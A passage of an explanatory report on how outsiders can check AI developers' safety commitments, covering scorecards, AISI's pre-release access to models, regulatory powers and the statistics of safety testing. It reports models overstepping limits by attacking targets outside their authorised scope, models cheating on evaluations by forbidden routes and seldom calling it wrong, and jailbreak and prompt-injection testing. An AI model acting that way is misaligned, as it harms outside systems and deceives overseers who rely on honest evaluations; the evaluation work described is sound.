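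Wang and colleagues produced the most careful scorecard of a government-backed set of promises. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, making 480 decisions in total. They looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to supplement their reading. A company received one point for an indicator if they found enough public evidence, and zero if the evidence was weak or absent.

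OpenAI scored highest with 25 points, or 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple scored lowest with 4, and the average score was about 53 per cent. Every company got a point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. No company got the point for supporting work to help citizens understand AI.

Two of the researchers scored everything separately before the whole team settled the differences. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6 per cent, which the study calls substantial agreement. That is a little generous, because two people answering yes-or-no questions at random will often agree by luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

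κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which the scorers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. If each scorer awarded a point about 53 per cent of the time, in line with the final average, then pₑ = 0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50. Kappa is then about 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is an estimate because the scorers' first-round averages may have differed from the final one. A kappa of about 0.51 suggests decent but far from perfect agreement, so readers shouldn't give much weight to a gap of one or two points between companies.

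The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the commitments. One commitment asks companies to protect children, and Meta received the point for working with the child-safety charity Thorn, even though end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation there. The scorers had decided to credit any constructive step that met a minimum standard, whatever else the company was doing. That rule is consistent, but another team could reasonably have decided not to give credit in such cases.

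#### How weighting changes the order

Counting all 30 indicators equally is also a choice about how much each topic matters. Seven indicators concern public reporting, and three concern the security of model weights, which thieves could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. Reporting therefore counts for more than twice as much as protecting the weights, a ratio that few people worried about dangerous models would choose deliberately.

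Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned two of the three points for weight security. The published results imply that Google earned one. The table shows the results if each of the three weight-security indicators counts three times, which raises the maximum score from 30 to 36.

| Company | Original score out of 30 | Weight-security points out of 3 | New score out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 2 | 29 |
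| Anthropic | 24 | 2 | 28 |
| Google | 23 | 1 | 25 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 2 | 26 |

Google's new score is 23 + (2 × 1) = 25, and Microsoft's is 22 + (2 × 2) = 26, so Microsoft overtakes Google although neither company has done anything differently. The two would tie at 24 with double weight. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their places, so the top of the ranking is somewhat less sensitive to the weighting than the middle. A monitor that publishes a ranking should try several reasonable weightings and report which positions stay the same under all of them.

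Indicators that do not apply to a company can also distort its score. Four of the 30 concern marking AI-generated sound and pictures, and companies whose models generate neither got those points automatically. If a company scored 11 points, including these four, counting only the 26 indicators that apply to it would lower its score from 37 per cent (11 out of 30) to 27 per cent (7 out of 26).

#### Other scorecards

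*Do AI Companies Make Good* examines whether companies kept their promises, but a company may score well on compliance only because it promised very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the quality of the promises themselves, using the documents that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit. The median score was about 18 per cent. By adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers, a company could raise its score to only 54 per cent. The study also found the wording so vague that outsiders often could not determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

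The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known regular index twice a year. The edition of 7 July 2026 covered nine companies. Seven researchers and governance experts graded them on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, as 민 reported. No company got an A in any of the six areas.

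Letter grades from experts can reflect things that a yes-or-no indicator misses, such as whether a safety team has real influence. But they are harder to reproduce, and NDTV gives no figure for how closely the seven reviewers agreed. The reviewers used public information and companies' answers to a survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not complete. Mistral said that the index did not suit its approach of publishing models for others to download and modify. This is a reasonable objection for some safeguards, which users can remove from a downloaded model, but a weaker reason for not answering a survey.

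#### Why the scores mostly measure disclosure

All of these scores depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. On the White House scorecard, a developer that publishes a good security policy its engineers ignore would score higher than one that has excellent security but tells outsiders nothing about it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security, but this does not show that they left their models unprotected. Some may have had good controls and sensibly avoided describing them in public, where thieves could learn about them. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence.

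The Future of Life Institute (2025) had the same problem when it rated companies' safety frameworks. In its supporting evidence, it noted that Anthropic's policy specified no way of looking for entirely new kinds of risk before release, but that the company ran red-teaming and bug bounty programmes that could help find them. A reviewer judging the policy document would mark Anthropic down, but one judging its practice might not. For several other companies, the institute could find no public framework.

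Large companies also have more people to write documents. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent on the White House scorecard, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The members may well behave better, but the association also publishes reports meant partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, so they have had help showing that they comply.

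Asking companies directly produces slightly different information. For the first anniversary of the White House commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review wrote to the seven original signatories, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders. The two studies broadly agree, which is reassuring, but both relied on the companies' own accounts.

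Disclosure is worth measuring because critics can examine the thresholds and results that a company publishes. But it is a mistake to present the score as a measure of safety. A monitor has reason to ask a low-scoring company for evidence, and can use a high score to decide which claims to check first.

AISI could fill one of the gaps from its own records. On the White House scorecard, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements with the American institute. The agreements are public, but most details of how much the institute saw, and how early, are not. AISI knows which developers gave it a model before release, for how many days, and with which functions missing. It could publish those facts once a year without revealing any test results. Some developers would dislike this, so AISI would be wise to agree the format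 with them first.

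## Getting access to models, records and staff

A monitor with only public documents can see that a company has set a threshold, but usually not whether its latest model has crossed it. To find that out, someone outside the company has to test the model, read the company's own results or question its staff. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that British regulators have no power to test an AI system before its release. AISI tests models by agreement, but in September 2026 its agreements failed to give it access to at least one important model.

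### What each level of access is good for

| What the monitor can use | What it can establish | Commitments it cannot check without this |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model treats ordinary customers today | Marking AI-generated pictures and sound; safeguards that a framework says are in the product |
| An early version before release | Whether the model is dangerous, while the company can still delay it | The Bletchley agreement on testing before release; an outside check of the Seoul promise to assess risks first |
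| A version with safeguards removed | The most the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Whether the model is above or below a capability threshold |
| Internal models never released | Risks during training, testing and use by the company's own staff | The Seoul promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks; the White House Accord's promise of controls against hacking |
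| Training and safety records | What the company knew, when it knew it and what it decided | Assessing risks during training; protecting the weights |
| Interviews with staff | How the rules work in practice | Giving safety work enough people and authority; effective checks by an internal team |

Anyone with an account can test the public product, but the company can close the accounts of people who repeatedly try to get round its safeguards. The results apply only to the version available on the day of the test.

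A tester given early access also needs to know that the company later releases the same model. The company can provide a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights, which changes if even one weight does. If the hashes from the test and the release match, the weights are the same. But a tester who can reach the model only over the internet has to trust the company to report both hashes correctly. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the filters and instructions around the model, which the company can change separately.

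The access a tester needs depends on how the safeguards work. Classifiers are separate programs that scan requests and answers, and a developer can switch them off for one tester. If the model was trained to refuse certain requests, the developer has to supply a different version, because the refusals are part of the model's weights. In July 2026 AISI tested agents with the developers' cyber classifiers off and internet access on, to measure the limits of what the agents could do, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Such results don't show what an ordinary customer could do, so a tester also needs the normal version. Comparing the two gives some idea of how well the safeguards work. eWeek adds that a legal duty to allow testing would have to specify whether it covers the model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and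 permission to run programs.

Drafters would also have to define "release". Anthropic gave its Mythos 5.1 model only to approved partners, and Google at first restricted Gemini 4 Argon in a similar way. A duty to allow testing "before public release" might not have covered either model. It also would not have covered the models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. A monitor can't ask for a model it doesn't know about, so it needs a list of the company's internal models and the date staff first used each one.

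Records are the best evidence of whether a company did what it promised. The business committee seems to have recognised this. Its ten questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, sent on 22 September, covered AISI's access to training data as well as to models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). The monitor should ask for an index of the records and choose from it, because a company that makes the selection will favour the tests that went well.

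Staff can explain things that nobody wrote down. The minutes may show that the safety team approved a release, but not that the team had only two days to object. Interviewers should see people separately, without their managers, and compare each account with the records.

### What AISI has agreed with the companies

By March 2026 the government had signed memoranda of understanding on AI with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic, according to an answer to an MP (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Such a memorandum normally sets out what the parties intend to do, and neither can sue if the other does not do it. Another MP asked whether the memoranda with the three frontier developers contained specific, measurable deliverables. Narayan replied that the government had signed them to support cooperation with industry and referred the MP to the published texts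 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A minister said in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) that AISI also talks to the main developers about how they are carrying out their safety frameworks. Those talks may give AISI some of the information a monitor would want from records, but MPs and the public cannot see what the companies tell it.

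The government has been inconsistent about naming the models AISI sees. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing. But in July he told MPs that AISI had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and in September the Cabinet Office told reporters that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ministers seem more willing to discuss access when AISI has it. In 2024 the Commons science committee asked the next government to name developers who did not submit their models, WiredGov reported. Publishing refusals would be more useful to a monitor than publishing successful requests, since a company has little reason to mention that it refused.

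A developer may also be tempted to present an AISI test as official approval. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the business committee's hearing on 13 October that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models, and that it could not stop a release it thought dangerous. At the same hearing Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole system was voluntary "for the moment", Infobae reported.

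An access agreement that a monitor can rely on should state how many days before release AISI gets the model, which versions and tools come with it, how much AISI can use it, and whether the company can stop AISI from publishing its findings. A company that accepted all of these terms could still be free to end the agreement, but its departure would at least be public.

### How access failed in September 2026

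American restrictions on foreign users began three months earlier, on 12 June, when the US government made Anthropic cut off access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after finding weaknesses in their safeguards. Two weeks later the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, according to Khaleej Times' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). A minister told the Lords that AISI had seen both models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commons science committee nevertheless concluded from the American restrictions that even an ally could cut Britain off from critical technology, MLex reported.

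Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, for approved partners only. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had given the model to American organisations similar to AISI for testing, but not to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

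Ministers did not confirm the report. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about it in the Commons on 9 September, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic.

AISI was more direct in a letter to the business committee that month, in which de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" (quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then offered a date during the recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

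De Zoete also wrote that AISI could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This defence is partly fair, because a hundred specialists can't examine every update. But Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards and strong hacking abilities, so a security institute would particularly want to test it.

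On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The stated purpose was to make American systems secure before partners received the models. The report still relies on unnamed sources. Politico cited a senior American official and another person who knew of the request. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

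It is less clear that the request explains the missing Mythos model. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, which fits the explanation but does not prove it. The American official told Politico that the policy was for the US to review every new frontier model first. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. Both could be true if American testers had finished with Astra in time for AISI to test it before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September report as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but the other accounts identify only Mythos 5.1.

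On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about this. The next day, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the newest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He said the UK government had spent several weeks working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to models before release. The word "retain" suggests that Britain had never lost access, and The Indian Express noted that ministers have never confirmed a wider loss. But LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* described the announcement as the reversal of a White House ban, and Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the ban had covered every testing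 body outside the United States.

Narayan's announcement is weaker evidence that access has been fully restored than the headlines suggested. The only model he named came from Google, while the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had already given Argon to a small group of users on 30 September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Narayan did not list the other models or say whether AISI now had Mythos 5.1. When asked how long the access would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

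MPs could settle most of this by asking AISI which models it received between 1 September and 12 October, and on what dates. AISI could answer without revealing anything about the models' weaknesses.

### Evaluators inside the company

A tester who has a model for a week learns little about how the company trained it or what happens afterwards. An embedded evaluator could watch a model approach a threshold during training, see whether the company ran the promised tests, and notice if managers changed the threshold. This would be the most direct way to check whether companies keep their Seoul promises to assess risks during training and not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable.

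In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first of three steps to control the speed of AI development. Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

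Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that, three days before the essay, Anthropic had promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Such access is useful, but a review after an incident usually has a fixed question and an end date, whereas an embedded evaluator should be there before anything goes wrong. Both companies then signed the White House Accord, which provides for outside assessors but does not require them to work inside the company.

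These are further promises, and do not show that an evaluator has started work. A monitor should ask both companies how many evaluators have started, who employs them and what they are allowed to see.

Australia's proposals go further. On 10 November its government proposed requiring frontier companies operating there to allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator to enforce the rules. A parliamentary committee then recommended that evaluators have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The phrase is a good starting point for a contract, but a new recruit in marketing has far less access than the head of a training team, so the contract should name a sufficiently senior role.

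Inspectors who work alongside the people they are checking can find it hard to stay independent. The American nuclear regulator has long stationed its own inspectors at power plants. It employs and pays them, gives them free access to the site, and moves them on after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff. By contrast, before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the American aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. A congressional investigation found that some of them had felt undue pressure from the company.

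For AI, the contract should include at least these terms:

- Someone other than the developer chooses the evaluators and decides when they leave.
- The developer pays into a common fund, so that no evaluator's salary depends on one company's goodwill.
- The evaluators can open internal models, test results and incident logs without asking each time, and the company records any refusal in writing.
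- They can report to AISI or a regulator without the company's approval. The company may ask them to remove trade secrets from the public version but cannot change the conclusions.
- They follow the same rules on shares and later jobs as a regulator's own staff.

Reporting is the most important of these. An evaluator who finds that a company has ignored its own threshold can't help the public if they have signed an agreement not to tell anyone. The nuclear inspectors work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could end a voluntary placement if the findings became inconvenient.

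### Powers a statute could give

Parliament has already given other regulators most of the powers an AI regulator would need, and the drafters of an AI bill could copy the wording of those powers. But Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot approve or refuse a new AI product in advance.

| Power | Existing British example | What it could obtain from a developer | Main weakness |
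|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | Test results, a list of internal models, incident logs | The company answers only what the notice asks |
| Test on demand | Ofcom can make an online service run a test and watch it remotely | A set evaluation of an unreleased model | The company controls the machines |
| Skilled person's report | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | An independent check of a safety claim | Few qualified people have no ties to developers |
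| Compulsory interview | FCA investigators and HSE inspectors | The reasons for a release | Key staff may be abroad |
| Inspection of premises | ICO and HSE | Records and systems in a British office | The important systems may be in America |

Of these powers, an information notice takes the fewest resources to use. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its answer, and that manager can commit an offence by failing to prevent a false one. This makes it harder for a company to leave the reply to a junior employee who doesn't know about an alarming test result. The regulator still has to ask the right question, so it would do well to request the index of the company's records first and then name the documents it wants.

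The FCA's power to require a report by a skilled person is probably the best template for independent verification. The FCA first decides what it wants to know, for example whether a bank's controls on money laundering work. It then tells the bank to appoint an expert the FCA has approved, or appoints one itself. The expert examines the bank and reports to the FCA, and the bank pays. An AI regulator could use the same steps to check whether a developer had tested a model against every threshold in its framework.

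Under this arrangement, a small regulator would not have to employ every kind of specialist. Its well-known drawback in finance is that the approved experts often come from consultancies that want other work from the same banks. An AI regulator would do better to appoint the experts itself and bar them from working for the developer for a period afterwards. If it appointed an expert for a year, with a right to work inside the company, it would in effect have an embedded evaluator whom the company could not dismiss.

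Interviews and inspections are more intrusive, and a regulator would need them less often. They are most useful when a company's documents contradict one another or the company says it has none.

The developers disagree about how much of this should be compulsory. At the October hearing, Liam Booth-Smith, who heads Anthropic in Europe, said that the rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, beginning with incident reporting. Google DeepMind's Owen Larter would not endorse a mandatory framework and said his company's priority was standards, while Meta's Rob Sherman welcomed Britain's existing sector regulators, Infobae reported. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that the White House reportedly asked to withhold models, were therefore the most willing to accept a law. A legal duty might suit them by giving them a respectable reason to refuse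 the next such request.

### Reaching a developer abroad

British courts have disagreed on how far powers of this kind reach, largely because of differences in the wording of the Acts. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not force KBR Inc, an American engineering company with British subsidiaries, to hand over documents it held abroad. The company did no business of its own in Britain, and the Act did not say that the power extended to foreign companies. In 2024, under a different Act, the Court of Appeal ruled that the CMA could demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen. An AI Act should therefore state plainly that it covers foreign developers and material they hold abroad, or the courts may take several years to settle that question in the first case.

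A foreign company may refuse to hand over information even when the law is clearly worded. The Online Safety Act applies to services abroad that have users in Britain, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its information requests. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that Ofcom had no authority over it.

The law is easier to enforce against the main frontier developers than against 4chan. OpenAI and Anthropic have sizeable offices in Britain and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, so they have staff, property and contracts that a British court can affect. They also have business customers who would not want to buy from a company that breaks the law. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download has much less to lose.

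The strongest way to secure access would be for Parliament to bar developers from offering a model to British customers until AISI has had it for a fixed period. The Online Safety Act already lets Ofcom ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to stop serving websites that break the law.

How well a condition on British sales would work depends on how much revenue the company would have to give up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns 4 per cent of its revenue in Britain and AISI needs access to a model for two weeks before launch. Delaying the launch only in Britain would put off at most 0.04 × 2/52, or about 0.15 per cent, of a year's revenue. Delaying it worldwide would put off up to 2/52, or about 3.8 per cent, nearly as much as the 4 per cent the company would lose by leaving Britain for the whole year. These are upper limits, because customers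 would go on paying for the older model. Companies would therefore probably accept a condition on British sales, but a British attempt to delay launches worldwide might persuade some to leave.

British customers would be among those harmed by the wait. Meta launched its social network Threads in Britain and the United States in July 2023 but kept it out of the EU until December, citing uncertainty about European rules. The EU has more than six times Britain's population, so a developer would find it even easier to leave Britain until last. Testing during the weeks when the company runs its own final checks would shorten the delay, and a company with nothing to hide would have little reason to object.

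Control over market access gives the UK much less influence over models that a company never sells. A developer that uses a model only inside its Californian offices doesn't need permission to enter the British market. Parliament could still require the developer to give AISI information about such models as a condition of selling its other products in Britain, but AISI would struggle to check whether the developer had disclosed them all.

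The US government could also block access altogether. In June it used legal restrictions to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. If it ordered a developer not to give a model to AISI, the developer would have to choose between American and British law, and would almost certainly obey the American order. Britain could then keep the product off its market but could not inspect it. In September the White House reportedly made only a request, which a British legal duty might well have outweighed.

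Britain would have more leverage if other countries made the same demand. The Australian committee suggested that developers who train their models abroad could meet its requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. If Britain and Australia both required evaluation and accepted each other's results, a developer could satisfy both with one test at AISI and would lose access to both markets if it refused.

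## Testing whether a safety claim is true

Disproving a safety claim is much easier than confirming it. One clear failure refutes the claim that a model never attacks outsiders, but a hundred runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3 per cent. The result also applies only to the tasks, tools and model version tested. AISI has published enough of its work on hacking to illustrate each stage of an evaluation and several ways it can go wrong.

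### From a claim to a set of tasks

OpenAI made a safety claim suitable for testing when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the launch, describes Astra as better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and "staying within its authorized scope". In the launch announcement, OpenAI reported that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

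The general claim is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who sets the scope or what the model is doing. A testable version would be that, in a hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets, Astra attacks targets that aren't on the list less often than Sol does. An evaluator can count those attacks, and the results could contradict the company's claim.

The evaluator also has to choose which harm to look for, because different harms need different tests. To test whether a criminal could use the model to take over a company's network, the evaluator should tell the model to attack and give it as much help as possible, to find out the most it can do. To test whether the model would attack someone without permission, the evaluator should avoid any encouragement, which would spoil the result. Press reports often confuse percentages from the two kinds of test, although the first measures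 the model's ability and the second measures its behaviour.

AISI began testing hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and left out the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI therefore used its analysis of the risks to develop "cyber ranges", simulated networks of many machines. It still uses both. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the narrower suite had 95 tasks in four levels of difficulty by the spring of 2026. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

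AISI uses the human completion times to measure how fast models are improving. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on just over a third of the narrow tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. By May 2026 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was solving all six every time, so the suite could no longer measure how far its ability extended beyond them.

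*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking exercises built for AISI to test for unauthorised attacks. In each one, the instructions specified the permitted targets, earlier attempts had failed, and the internet appeared to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated the network and any people the agent contacted, so nothing could reach a real system. The researchers recorded how far each run went towards a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people rely on.

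### Finding out the most a model can do

A model may fail a test of ability because the evaluator gave it too small a computing budget. Evaluators usually measure this budget by the tokens the model reads and writes. AISI caps its narrow tasks at 2.5 million tokens each so it can compare models from different years. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt.

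Token budgets matter even more on the cyber ranges. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was still making progress near that limit. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which has stronger defences and no planted way in. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest OpenAI model tested, used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have ended that run about 3 per cent of the way through, and an evaluator using that cap could have reported in good faith that the model could not break in.

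Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* noted that AISI treats even its successful results as a minimum for what a model can do. A company that hopes to stay below one of its own thresholds has a reason to test less hard than AISI does. Before accepting a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a monitor should therefore ask what token budget, number of attempts, and tools the model was given, and whether its safeguards were off.

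Cheating distorts results in the other direction, making a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked sometimes tried to reach the answer by a forbidden route, such as searching online for the solution. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of Sol. Asking the models afterwards helps little, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing, which is slow, and to the best of their knowledge no cheating has inflated the published results.

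### Testing the safeguards

The evaluator next tests whether a customer could get at the dangerous ability, by switching the filters back on and trying to get past them. AISI records how long its specialists need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable. Several hours of work will discourage a casual user but not a foreign intelligence service, so the figure is most useful for comparing models.

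Companies usually publish a success rate instead. OpenAI reports that its models' resistance to hidden instructions in web pages and documents rose from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent with Astra. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, which is about eighteen times lower. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a chance p of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

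1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.0021, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 330 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and companies block suspicious accounts, but the calculation shows how a low success rate per attempt can make a system seem safer than it is.

Safeguard testers who stop too early can also report a product as safer than it is. In 2025 the American centre, then called CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web. Its team at first thought that nobody could exploit them, but after more analysis it produced an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI credits this kind of work with making its products more secure.

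AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers for the Astra exercises. Souly and colleagues think these filters would probably have stopped much of what they saw, which is reasonable, but the exercises didn't test it. The obvious follow-up is to run the same 100 exercises with the filters on and publish both rates.

### How much ten attempts can show

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. In May a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. This increase doesn't by itself show that the model became twice as good in a month.

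With so few attempts, luck has a large effect. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true success rates fit reasonably well with a result:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is centred on 0.356 with a margin of 0.248 on each side, so it runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. The table applies the formula to AISI's results. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts for Zero Energy.

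| Range | Model | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

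The first two intervals overlap a lot, but this does not rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the results directly. Under Fisher's exact test, a common method for small samples, a gap at least this large would turn up about 37 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally good. The two results alone therefore do not establish that the newer version is better.

The newer version is probably better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems that no model had finished before. Counting the steps completed also helps to compare versions, because the table counts an attempt as a failure whether it reaches step 31 or stops at step 2.

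An evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30 and 60 per cent. On Zero Energy, 42 runs would cost roughly $7,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. For a body with AISI's budget, paying for the computing would be easier than finding people to read the transcripts of 42 runs that lasted 15 hours each.

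Small changes in published counts also need an explanation. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's post in May reported 3 of 10. The difference is not statistically important, but readers need to know whether AISI ran new attempts or recounted the old ones.

#### When nothing goes wrong

A safety claim often depends on a result of zero. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tests and the model never misbehaves. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95 per cent level is the p that solves

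(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.03. If the model really misbehaved 3 per cent of the time, an evaluator would still see 100 clean runs about once in every twenty such tests. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs. To support a claim that failures happen less than once in a thousand runs, an evaluator would need about 3,000 runs without one. Ten clean runs would allow a true rate as high as 26 per cent.

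OpenAI's "0%" for Astra therefore means little without the number of runs. The company partly accepted this on 9 September, when it added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". More runs of the same tests wouldn't establish it either, because the arithmetic applies only to situations like those tested.

### What happened when AISI tested OpenAI's claim

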